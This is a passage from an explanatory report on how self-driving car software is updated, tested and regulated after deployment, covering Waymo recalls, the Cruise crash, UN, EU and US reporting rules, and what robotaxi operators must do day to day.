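Engineers first try to reproduce the event by feeding the car's sensor recordings into the same software version and checking whether it makes the same decision. Then they change one thing at a time. If they edit the recording so that the officer stays visible, and the software now waits, losing sight of the officer was probably the cause. This explains one collision but doesn't show how often the fault occurs. Some faults also don't reappear, for instance because they depended on one of the car's computers running a fraction of a second late.

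The engineers next search the fleet's recordings for similar cases. A search by label finds scenes in which the software or a reviewer marked someone directing traffic. A search by features, the numbers a neural network computes from each image, can find scenes that resemble the collision even if nobody labelled them. Both can miss the cases the engineers need most, in which the network mistook an officer for an ordinary pedestrian.

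The new training data should also include raised arms that do not mean stop, such as a pedestrian waving to a friend, or the car may learn to stop for anyone who raises an arm. The engineers also keep some events out of training to use as a test. They have to divide the data by event, not by image, because if images from one junction end up in both sets, the model can pass the test by recognizing the junction.

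After retraining, engineers rerun a library of old scenarios to check that the new version still works on them. Suppose the library contains 3,000 encounters with stopped school buses and the new version handles every one correctly. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. Waymo's safety chief has spoken of thousands of such encounters a week, so a fleet with that failure rate could drive past several stopped buses every week. Even this bound is optimistic, because it assumes that the library is a random sample of what the cars will meet.

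Another weakness of recordings is that the other road users in them cannot react. If the new version brakes where the old one kept going, the recorded van behind will drive through the car. A simulator replaces the van with a model of a driver who brakes too, and it can vary the scene thousands of times, with the officer further away or hidden for longer. But the results depend on the model. If the simulated drivers are more alert than real ones, the simulator will miss some rear-end crashes.

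Before a new version takes control, it can run in the background on cars in service, which engineers often call shadow mode. It receives live sensor data and makes decisions, but the old version still controls the car. Each disagreement between the two arises in a real, current scene and is worth examining. However, shadow mode cannot show what would have happened if the new version had been driving. For example, if the new version would have stopped for an officer but the old version drives past, the new version's later decisions respond to a situation it would not have got into.

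For that, the firm has to let some cars drive with the new software. Running both versions in the same city during the same weeks helps ensure that weather and traffic affect them equally. Suppose the two groups drive equal distances and record 12 close passes in total, 10 of them by cars with the new version. If the versions were equally safe, cars with the new one would account for 10 or more of the 12 by chance only about 2% of the time.

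A small release reveals much less about rare faults. If each car drives 1,000 miles a week, 100 cars have only about a 10% chance of revealing a once-per-million-miles fault within a week, while 1,000 cars have a 63% chance. The firm is therefore still testing the software as it widens the release. Even the urgent fix for Waymo's August 2025 release took 12 days to roll out.

Each car should also keep the previous version so the firm can return to it quickly. Going back limits how long a bad release stays on the road, but it restores the fault that the release was meant to correct. The old version may also no longer work with newer maps or sensors. If both versions are dangerous in the same situation, the firm has to keep its cars away from that situation or park them.

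### Why retraining is harder to contain

When a programmer edits a written rule, such as the distance a car keeps from cones, other engineers can find every part of the program that uses it, though they may still overlook how it interacts with another rule. Retraining a neural network, by contrast, changes numbers that the network uses for many different scenes.

Retraining a system to fix one error can cause another. Suppose a detector for roadworks scores each object as 0.6 × (how orange it is) + 0.6 × (how much it is shaped like a barrier), and reports roadworks above 0.5. An orange delivery van, with 1 for colour and 0 for shape, scores 0.6, so the car brakes unnecessarily. Training on pictures of such vans lowers the weight on colour to 0.4, which reduces the van's score to 0.4 and fixes the problem. But a barrier half hidden by a truck, with 1 for colour and 0.1 for shape, used to score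 0.66 and now scores 0.46. The car no longer detects it, even though the training pictures of barriers did not change.

Real networks have millions of weights or more, but the same thing happens. One small training step of size η changes the error on an old example by roughly

−η (g_old · g_new)

where g_old and g_new list how strongly the error on the old and the new example depends on each weight. If both examples push the weights the same way, the product is positive and the old example improves as well. If they push in opposite directions, the old one gets worse.

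The usual way to protect what already worked is to retrain on old and new data together. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) describes a stricter method, which stores some old examples and alters any training step that would increase the error on them. The method doesn't give this protection to situations that have no stored example.

### A better average with new mistakes

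Suppose the old model is right in 95% of cases and the new one in 96%. The averages leave a wide range of possibilities:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 91–95% of cases | 0–4% |
| Old model wrong | 1–5% | 0–4% |

The upper right cell contains the regressions. In the worst case, the new model fails only on cases the old one handled, so it breaks 4% of all cases while repairing 5%. If the two models' errors were independent, the update would break 3.8% of cases (0.95 × 0.04), which means that out of a million cases it would break 38,000 and repair 48,000. Models trained on similar data tend to share many errors, so the true number of regressions is usually lower, but engineers can find it only by comparing the models case by case.

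*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) calls these new mistakes "negative flips" and reduces them by adding a penalty during training whenever the new model's output departs from the old one's. The penalty has a weight of α on examples the old model got wrong and α + β on those it got right, so training pushes the new model harder to match the old one where the old one was right. Flips fell further when the old model was a group of networks whose answers were combined. This makes sense because two networks trained on identical data from different random starting values will disagree on some cases, and combining several networks cancels part of that randomness. However, the car then has to run them all, or the engineers have to train a single network to imitate the group.

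The best methods still leave many regressions. *MUSCLE*, a 2024 paper by Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, reports up to 40% fewer negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) when updating the language model Llama 1 to Llama 2. Most of this research uses image collections and language tasks, so it is weak evidence of how often a robotaxi's software regresses.

Regressions can also mislead the people who work with a system. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) showed that an update can make an AI more accurate but make the team of human and AI perform worse. The person has learned when to trust the old version, and the new one fails in some cases where the old one was reliable. A nurse who reads a diagnostic program's results every day could easily trust the updated program in such a case.

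It makes more sense to weigh regressions by the harm they could do than to refuse any update that breaks something, because a firm that did that would release almost nothing, including updates that prevent injuries. Hesitating for an extra second at an empty junction may be acceptable if the vehicle also detects more cyclists. But for a short list of abilities, such as staying stopped for a school bus, a single new failure should block the release until someone has explained it.

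### Narrowing the service in the meantime

Retraining and testing can take weeks, while vehicles with the fault remain on the road. The firm can remove much of the danger sooner by narrowing the operating conditions. A new weather limit or map change can take effect the same day without altering the learned components. Waymo relied on such restrictions in three of its 2026 recalls.

Waymo's flooding recall, 26E026, came after an empty car drove into deep water on 20 April. The Next Web reports that the water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio. Waymo restricted its service that day and decided on a recall four days later. Its filing with NHTSA describes the restriction as an interim remedy and the final remedy as still in development. NHTSA told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the final remedy.

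The interim remedy failed in Atlanta in May, when a road flooded before any official alert. Waymo then paused all service in five cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told the publication that a pause was right in the short term but that a robotaxi service must eventually work in bad weather.

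Waymo's robotaxi service in San Antonio was closed to passengers for about five months after a flooding incident in April. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that Waymo improved the cars' ability to detect floodwater and made its weather alerts respond faster. The cars drove around the city for a few weeks without customers before Waymo readmitted passengers in September, at first from a waiting list. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in the city could order a ride from 14 October.

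It is unclear whether the September software is the final remedy that Waymo promised in the recall. Campbell reported that flooded streets in San Francisco stopped several of its cars in November, and that Waymo paused its service there too. But the fault in the recall was that cars slowed down and kept going, so a car that stops short of deep water has avoided that fault, though it may still block the street.

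The recall over freeway construction zones, 26E035, ended worse. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help its cars recognise and respond to closures, according to its filing with NHTSA. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Knowing in advance which ramps will close may prevent incidents like those in Phoenix, but it is less likely to stop a car from driving between cones from the next lane.

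Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones more reliably, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car down if it might already be in one. Waymo also expanded what remote staff could do to help a car in a closed zone. It began installing the software on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. Bay Area freeways came last, and Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, expected the cars back there within days of 30 July.

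By October, Waymo cars were entering closed freeway lanes again. On 11 November, two days after the last three of these incidents, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the cars from the state's freeways. The DMV pointed out that the latest incidents had come after the restrictions and corrections that followed the incidents of 18 May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had previously allowed it in five of its 13 operating areas. A new recall, 26E086, again uses the freeway restriction as a temporary remedy while Waymo works on the software, according to Rivers.

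Both restrictions on freeway driving protected people while they lasted, and the problems came after Waymo lifted them. Its filing for 26E035 gives the dates of the software update but not the test result the cars had to achieve before returning to freeways. For a test to support a claim that the cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closed lanes, they would need to encounter about 3,000 without entering any. A restriction makes this data harder to collect, because cars that stay off freeways encounter no closed freeway lanes. Waymo could collect it with safety drivers on board, or by running the new software in cars that people are driving, without giving it control.

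The California order may improve matters, because the DMV will keep the freeway ban until Waymo shows the agency that its correction works. But the ban also moves trips onto city streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians, so it may replace one risk with another.

### Approving the process, or approving the change

Two sets of rules deal directly with updates after approval. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, covers vehicle software in countries that apply it, including EU countries. It requires the manufacturer to have a software update management system, meaning a documented way of preparing, checking and recording updates. An authority inspects this system and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years.

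Under the regulation, the manufacturer must know which software each vehicle is running and confirm that an update is compatible with it. The manufacturer must also assess whether the update affects safety or anything the original approval covered. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before sending the update out. If an installation fails or stops partway, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or reach a safe state.

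These rules prevent some basic mistakes, such as installing the wrong version or losing track of which cars have which version. They are less helpful with regressions. The duty to restore old software applies when an installation fails, but a car can drive badly after an update that installed correctly. The assessment of what an update affects also depends on how well the engineers understand it, and they might not see that a change to how a car predicts traffic affects how it behaves around school buses. The United States does not apply the regulation, and NHTSA does not approve software updates in advance.

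The FDA's predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits with its application to sell a device, covers specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The plan has to describe those changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The test protocol covers the data, the retraining, the pass marks and how the update will reach users. Each update has to pass those tests, and a change outside the plan may still need a new application.

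An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps people without ultrasound training take pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and the agency's 2021 action plan for AI software highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change control plan. In a study by Narang, Bae and colleagues (2021), eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used the software to scan 240 patients. Experts found the pictures good enough to judge the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber in 98.8% of the patients. An update would need to preserve that performance, so a good plan would set a minimum for it.

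Setting the pass mark beforehand makes it harder to adjust the test to fit the result. It also forces the manufacturer to work out how much data it needs. Suppose a diagnostic program detects 90% of patients with a disease, and the plan allows an update to lose at most two percentage points. If its true performance has not changed, an 80% chance of showing this with 95% confidence requires

n = 0.9 × 0.1 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.02² ≈ 1,400

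patients who have the disease. A manufacturer that tests each update on 100 such patients could easily miss a loss of five points.

Congress gave the scheme a basis in law in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The route is now well established, but it is harder to say how well it works. An update made under a plan requires no new application, so there is no new public summary of an FDA review. Outsiders can see that the agency accepted a plan more easily than they can see how the updates performed. The EU's AI Act similarly does not count changes as a "substantial modification" if the provider planned them and the original assessment covered them.

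The UN regulation can handle an update that nobody foresaw, but it mainly checks how the firm works. A change control plan tests the updated system against a stated standard, but it covers only changes that someone could describe in advance. Such a plan would suit retraining a scan reader for a new scanner much better than correcting a robotaxi that has just driven between traffic cones. For faults it cannot predict, a firm could still agree on the tests in advance, such as a fixed set of school-bus and roadworks scenarios that every release must pass.

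### Learning while in use

A model that learned continuously could adapt to a new kind of scooter within days. The main objection is that it would skip every step between an event in the field and an update to the fleet. Each change would affect the car's driving before anyone had rerun the old scenarios, and there might be no tested version to return to.

A car also lacks reliable feedback on its own mistakes. If it fails to detect a stopped school bus and drives past without incident, it may learn from the event as an example of normal driving. Weeks without roadworks could weaken its ability to handle them, since new training would keep changing the weights without any roadworks examples to preserve that ability. People can also influence what the car learns by changing what it sees, for example by repeatedly stepping in front of it for fun.

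IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four levels. Its 2010 edition advises against software that reconfigures itself while running, and against using AI to correct faults, at all but the lowest level.

There are exceptions where the adaptation is narrow and the feedback is good. The iLet, an insulin pump that the FDA cleared in 2023, starts with only the patient's body weight and then keeps adjusting its doses. In a 13-week trial with 326 participants, the Bionic Pancreas Research Group (2022) found that average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% among people using the device and stayed at 7.7% in the comparison group.

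The pump's method of adapting is fixed, so the trial could test it as a whole. A sensor measures the patient's glucose every few minutes, so an excessive dose soon shows up. A bad adjustment also affects only one patient. A robotaxi could adapt in a similarly limited way, for instance by correcting for a camera that has shifted slightly in its mounting. Learning when it may drive past a line of cones is much riskier, because the car may get no sign of a mistake until it reaches the people working behind the cones.

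## What must the manufacturer monitor, report and correct after sale?

The manufacturer owns the recordings, mileage and software histories that could show whether an update went wrong. Outsiders see them only if the manufacturer volunteers them or a law requires it to share them. On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the United Nations forum that writes vehicle rules, approved UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, which would create such duties in much of the world.

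### Who has to follow the UN rules, and from when

The two texts share their technical requirements but belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement among countries that mostly use type approval, including the EU's members, the UK and Japan. An approval from one of these countries is valid in the others that apply the regulation. The global technical regulation falls under a 1998 agreement, which also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own cars. The United States, Canada and China belong to the 1998 agreement but never joined the 1958 one.

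According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), twelve members, including the United States, China and the EU, established the global regulation by consensus on 24 June, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. It took effect immediately, but only as an entry in a UN registry, and manufacturers do not have to follow it until a government puts it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that each member should start that process, and that a member that finds it cannot adopt the text should give the UN its reasons in writing.

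Regulation 185 should enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless too many members object, because the six-month objection period began only with the United Nations notice of 30 July. It will not bind members that object or give notice that they do not intend to apply it on that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) both wrongly put its entry into force about a month after the vote.

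China already has its own binding standard. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the government published it on 30 July 2026 and that it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and all types a year later. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. US law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and much of the UN text is neither. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027.

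### What the manufacturer has to set up

The UN rules require the manufacturer to have a safety management system, which is the set of procedures, responsibilities and records by which a firm finds hazards, decides who must deal with them and checks that they did. As Sidley describes the January 2026 draft, the system must cover the vehicle's whole life, from development to the years after deployment, with periodic independent audits from inside and outside the firm. An auditor might pick one odd event from the fleet's records and follow it from the car's alarm to the engineer who analysed it and the manager who decided what to do. This can expose a firm that ignores its own warnings, but it is less likely to catch a fault that engineers misunderstood while following every procedure.

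The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, in which it argues that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The text sets few numerical limits. It requires, for example, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", and the manufacturer must show how its system meets such requirements. *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) describes the general benchmark as a driver who is at least competent and careful. Draft guidance collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) tells manufacturers to explain how they define and apply this benchmark. Two manufacturers could therefore satisfy the same regulation with different definitions of a competent and careful driver, and an authority would need considerable expertise to notice that one definition was less demanding.

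In-service monitoring is meant to keep the safety case accurate after approval. The manufacturer must monitor its vehicles in use, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and revise its hazard analysis accordingly.

Finally, each vehicle needs a data storage system for automated driving, which records safety-related information about how the driving system performed. The draft requires protection against tampering, a standard output format and an electronic interface that lets investigators retrieve the data. It also requires the manufacturer to supply the information needed to interpret the data. Investigators can then read a recording without the manufacturer's engineers present, but they still rely on the manufacturer to explain what each value means.

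### Which events count

An annex to the regulation lists the events that manufacturers must report. Besides serious collisions, the drafting papers discuss vehicles that drive outside their operating conditions or fail to reach a safe state when they need to. The guidance provides templates for short-term and periodic reports.

For some collisions, the reporting threshold depends on the event data recorder, a device that saves a few seconds of data when a car crashes. In passenger cars, one of its usual triggers is a change in speed of more than 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. This works for a crash between two cars but not for one with a pedestrian, because a two-tonne car travelling at 30 km/h slows by only about 1 km/h when it hits a 70 kg person. A reporting rule therefore has to count injuries as well as impacts. The UN rule for recorders in heavy vehicles has no representative threshold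 of this kind. Proposed guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would allow heavy-vehicle manufacturers to choose one but would not require them to.

What the firm does after recording an event also matters. Drafting papers on GlobalAutoRegs (2026) include a proposal from SAE, the engineering standards body, to count a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it is one. Another proposal would have manufacturers analyse every event without expecting each analysis to lead to a correction (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Both ideas are reasonable, since most hard braking calls for no repair. But a new fault usually looks infrequent at first, and the manufacturer, which would have to pay for a recall, makes the first estimate of how often it occurs.

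The European Commission is testing indicators that might give earlier warning than crashes do. Its October 2026 paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, used recordings from a US driving study with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The gap to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where guessing scores 0.5. A score of 0.883 means the measure ranks a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision, the seconds left before impact if nobody changes speed, scored 0.832. However, the study recorded human drivers, and a driverless car may fail in ways that neither measure picks up. The same working group has listed such indicators for its next phase of work, along with in-service reporting and the treatment of software updates.

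Regulation 185 also has gaps. The UK has identified requirements with no specific assessment, and assessments with no corresponding requirement. Proposed guidance might settle some of these questions, but WP.29 could adopt it no earlier than March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). That is several weeks after the regulation is due to enter into force.

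### Three speeds of reporting in the EU

The EU has had its own reporting rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, under Regulation 2022/1426. The manufacturer must notify the authorities and the European Commission without delay of a critical occurrence, meaning a collision that happens while the driving system is engaged and causes an injury needing medical attention, damage above a threshold or an airbag deployment. Within one month, it must report certain other listed events that it needs to remedy. Every year, it must send the approval authority evidence that the system performs in the field as well as it did in the original assessment.

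The yearly report is the most demanding of these because the manufacturer has to show that its cars meet the performance requirements, which include traffic rules, even if they have had no crashes. A well-run authority would probably have used such a report to ask about school buses.

The powers to act on these reports come mainly from Regulation 2018/858, the EU's general law on vehicle approval. If a vehicle presents a serious risk, the manufacturer must correct it immediately and inform the authorities. National authorities can restrict its use or order a recall, and the Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle.

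In March 2026 the European Union amended Regulation 2022/1426 and added a separate annex of requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself after the driver gets out. The amendment also revised the annex on how authorities assess driving systems.

### Why the AI Act mostly leaves cars alone

A robotaxi relies on AI for nearly everything it does, so one might expect the EU's AI Act to govern it. Two of the Act's articles cover what a manufacturer must do after sale. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its manufacturer, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The provider must follow a written monitoring plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation.

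Article 73 covers serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

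Under Article 73, the provider must also tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. When a firm can replace software overnight, a hasty fix may protect future patients or passengers but destroy the evidence, so the firm needs to preserve an exact copy of the version involved.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and amendments in 2026 postponed the rules that define those systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as software that screens job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, most device makers will report under medical device law, because Article 73 limits their reports under the Act to breaches of fundamental rights.

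The Act applies less directly to cars, because very few of its articles directly cover road vehicles, aircraft or trains. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. These include requirements on training data, record-keeping and human oversight, for example, but not Articles 72 and 73. A robotaxi firm's duty to report a crash in Europe therefore comes from vehicle law. The firm does not have to report the same crash under two systems, but if the vehicle rules are weak, no general AI rule makes up for it.

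### Crash reports and recalls in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and no federal standard covers how well an automated system drives. NHTSA therefore depends heavily on what it learns after cars are on the road. Its main source is the Standing General Order, in force since 2021, which requires named companies to report crashes in which an automated system was running at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. Since June 2025, they have had five days to report a crash that killed someone, put someone in hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. They report lesser crashes that cause more than $1,000 of damage monthly.

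The order covers crashes only, so Waymo had nothing to report under it when its cars drove past stopped school buses without hitting anyone.

Recall law is broader because it covers any defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, even if it has not caused a crash. A manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that such a defect exists. The weak point is the start of that period. The manufacturer may not lawfully delay the decision once it has the facts, but it is the first to judge whether it has them. Waymo, for example, decided on its school bus recall about a month after deciding to send out the fix. If a manufacturer refuses to recall a vehicle, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, which the manufacturer can challenge in court.

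States can act faster than the federal agency. California's DMV, for example, issues permits for driverless cars and can suspend them immediately, which gives it more power in an emergency.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who can stop operation | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, expected January 2027 | Critical and other significant events on a set list | Short-term and periodic reports | The approval authority, by withdrawing approval | Reports go to authorities; draft guidance deals with confidentiality and publication |
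| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Serious collisions; other listed events; yearly proof of performance | Without delay; one month; one year | Approval and market surveillance authorities | Serious-risk recalls, on the EU's Safety Gate website |
| US crash order and recall law | Crashes; safety defects | Five days or monthly; five working days after the firm determines a defect | NHTSA, through a recall order; states, through permits | Crash data with some parts withheld; recall filings |
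| EU AI Act, Article 73 (not cars) | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 in certain cases | Market surveillance authorities | Reports go to authorities under confidentiality rules |

The United States publishes the most crash data. Anyone can download NHTSA's crash file, and the independent studies of Waymo's record depend on it. But firms can ask the agency to withhold the written description of a crash, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the software version, which outsiders would need to judge an update.

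### The Cruise crash

A crash in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023 tested the American reporting system. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in the city, reported the crash on time but left out the most important fact, that its car had dragged a pedestrian. A human driver had hit the woman as she crossed the street and thrown her into the path of the Cruise car. The car braked but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

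The car's software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The car was programmed to move out of traffic after a side collision, which is sensible unless someone is under the car.

Regulators could reasonably put most of the blame on the human driver, who fled, for what happened up to the Cruise car's first stop. But the dragging over the last 20 feet revealed a separate fault in how the car behaved after a collision, and every car in the fleet had it.

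More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company's first meeting with NHTSA the next morning, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. In meetings with officials, Cruise's staff chose to rely on playing the video, and nobody pointed out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably tried to show the whole recording but that a poor internet connection had interfered. The California DMV maintained that it saw only the part up to the first stop and learned of the rest from another agency. A poor connection cannot explain why Cruise's written crash reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

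On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide. In November it recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay put after a similar collision. Cruise estimated that without the change, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless fleet had covered only about five million miles by then, so it could easily have driven for years before another such crash confirmed the problem.

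The financial penalties came later and were small. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. These total about $2.1 million, while General Motors put Cruise's losses for 2023 at about $2.7 billion. Losing its permits and the public's trust did Cruise far more damage. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

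The DMV and NHTSA needed the complete recording and a clear account of what happened after the first stop. Cruise had the data, since its cameras and sensors had recorded the event well enough for engineers to reconstruct it within hours. A shorter deadline would not have helped, because the rule at the time already required a first report within one day. The case also suggests that a firm deciding what to disclose will worry more about losing its permit than about a fine. This worry encourages the firm to be candid if it expects the truth to come out, but otherwise gives it a reason to hide a fault.

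Cruise's investigators could trace the fault to a particular part of the software. That may become harder as firms adopt end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. In an October 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan warned that such systems make it difficult to reproduce a failure and find its root cause. A manufacturer might therefore report every event honestly without being able to explain it.

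### What the records cost, and who chooses them

Manufacturers object that broad duties to record and keep data cost too much for what the data reveal. The trade bodies OICA and CLEPA, which represent carmakers and parts suppliers, applied this argument to trucks and buses in the UN talks. In a paper collected by GlobalAutoRegs, they argued that sudden deceleration is an unreliable sign of a crash, and that a recorder triggered by it would save too much data to keep for several months.

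Storage costs depend on how much data the vehicle records and how often. In a hypothetical fleet of 4,000 cars, hard braking triggers a recording five times a day per car, and storage costs one cent per gigabyte per month. If each recording holds 30 seconds of full sensor data at one gigabyte a second, a year's recordings fill 219 million gigabytes and cost about $2.2 million a month to keep. If each recording holds only a megabyte of speeds, positions and system states, they cost about $73 a month. Keeping full sensor data for a year's crashes, assuming 1,000 of them, would cost about $300 a month. The industry's objection is therefore sound for full recordings with sensitive triggers, but weak for basic logs of many events and full recordings of crashes.

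Critics worry about the opposite problem, that regulators see only what the manufacturer has selected. The firm designs the triggers, decides which events are significant, estimates how often they occur and describes them. Even an honest firm can get this wrong, because engineers who believe in their product may read an ambiguous event as harmless.

This objection is harder to answer. Audits and recorders that investigators can read for themselves help, but both work best when investigators already know what to look for. Regulators also need sources that the firm does not control, such as police reports, complaints and the cameras on Austin's school buses. In Cruise's case, the most important part of the crash recording lasted only a few seconds, so regulators could require a firm's first report of a crash to include the complete recording, from well before the impact until the car has been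 parked or towed away.

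## What does the operator have to do once there is no driver?

A manufacturer can meet every legal duty to record and report and still not know that one of its cars left the depot with mud on a sensor, so someone has to run the vehicles from day to day. In an ordinary taxi, the driver does much of this work. Many of the tasks are not driving, such as checking the tyres, deciding whether the fog is too thick, helping passengers with suitcases and calling an ambulance after a crash. A driverless taxi service needs another way to get each of these done.

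### Where the driver's tasks go

| What the driver did | Who or what does it in a driverless taxi | What the operator has to arrange |
|---|---|---|
| Steered, braked and obeyed signs | The driving system, which the manufacturer designs and corrects | Cars that run only approved software and stay within their operating conditions |
| Checked the vehicle before setting off | Self-tests in the car, and depot staff | Inspections, cleaning, repairs and a rule for holding back a doubtful car |
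| Judged the weather and the road | On-board monitors | Forecasts, local knowledge and a decision to open, restrict or suspend the service |
| Obeyed police and firefighters | The driving system for hand signals, remote staff for conversation | A phone line that someone always answers, and briefings for local crews |
| Helped passengers | Remote staff, over a speaker | People who can reach the car when talking is not enough |
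| Secured a crash scene and gave first aid | Nobody in the car | A quick call to the emergency services, and a recovery crew |
| Reported a crash | The car records it, and the manufacturer or operator notifies the authorities | Preserved data and an agreement on who reports what |

It is unclear who takes over some of the driver's duties. German traffic rules still require a driver to put out a warning triangle after a breakdown, make sure children are properly strapped in and help the injured after a crash. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, points out that no provision assigns these duties to the driving system or the person supervising it. Companies therefore have to interpret the rules themselves.

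Each decision also affects more vehicles. A taxi driver who sets off in thick fog puts one car at risk, while a duty manager who keeps a 500-car service open in the same fog puts all 500 at risk. The operator's main job is to decide under what conditions the whole fleet may run, and to make sure those conditions hold.

### A day at the depot

Railway and airline operators already have safety management systems like the ones new UN rules require of car manufacturers. In *Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations*, McDermid and Parsons (2023) work out what an operator has to add to its safety management system when an autonomous machine arrives at a site such as a factory or a campus. They recommend reviewing the whole system afterwards, because new procedures may conflict with old ones. The paper proposes a framework but reports no trial of it, so it is better evidence of what operators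 should consider than of how much the framework would improve safety.

At a robotaxi depot, a duty manager might start by checking the day's forecast, roadworks and large events against the operating conditions. McDermid and Parsons distinguish lasting limits, such as ground where the machine tends to get stuck, from temporary ones, such as an area closed while a crew recovers a vehicle. They also want the operator to know where radio contact drops out, and to have a procedure for a machine that stays out of contact too long. Depot staff may have useful local knowledge, such as that a certain underpass floods well before the weather service issues an alert.

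Staff then clean the sensors and check their alignment. If a camera has turned by half a degree in its mounting, a pedestrian 50 metres away appears about 44 centimetres to one side of their true position (50 × tan 0.5° = 0.44). The system could then register someone as being on the kerb when they are in the road.

Anyone who cleans or repairs the car must first be certain that it cannot drive off. McDermid and Parsons call this isolating the autonomy and consider it paramount. After an accident, firefighters need their own way to verify that the car is isolated, and an assurance that nobody can switch the system back on remotely.

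The operator usually does not write software updates, but it has to manage their rollout. It might activate a new version only at the depot, test it in a closed area, and keep a way to restore the previous version. If an update installs correctly on 98% of a 500-car fleet, ten cars are still running the old version, and the operator has to find them before morning if the update fixed a dangerous fault. Staff also need a briefing on what has changed, because a mechanic who has learned how close the car lets people come before it moves may misjudge that distance after the next release.

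Some hazards only show up at the site. McDermid and Parsons mention a farm vehicle that always chooses the same route over rough ground until the ground turns to mud. They also point out that several machines can create a dangerous situation together even when each works exactly as specified. The manufacturer of any one of them might find nothing wrong in its data, so the operator has to collect reports from people on the site and pass them on.

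Suspending service takes preparation. Five hundred cars need somewhere to go, some of them have passengers, and a fleet that stops all at once can block streets that ambulances need. The operator therefore has to decide in advance what would trigger a suspension, who can order one, including overnight, and where the cars should wait. McDermid and Parsons also want the operator to have agreements with the manufacturer on support hours, call-out times and help after an accident. The operator should negotiate these before any crash happens.

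### Germany names a keeper and a supervisor

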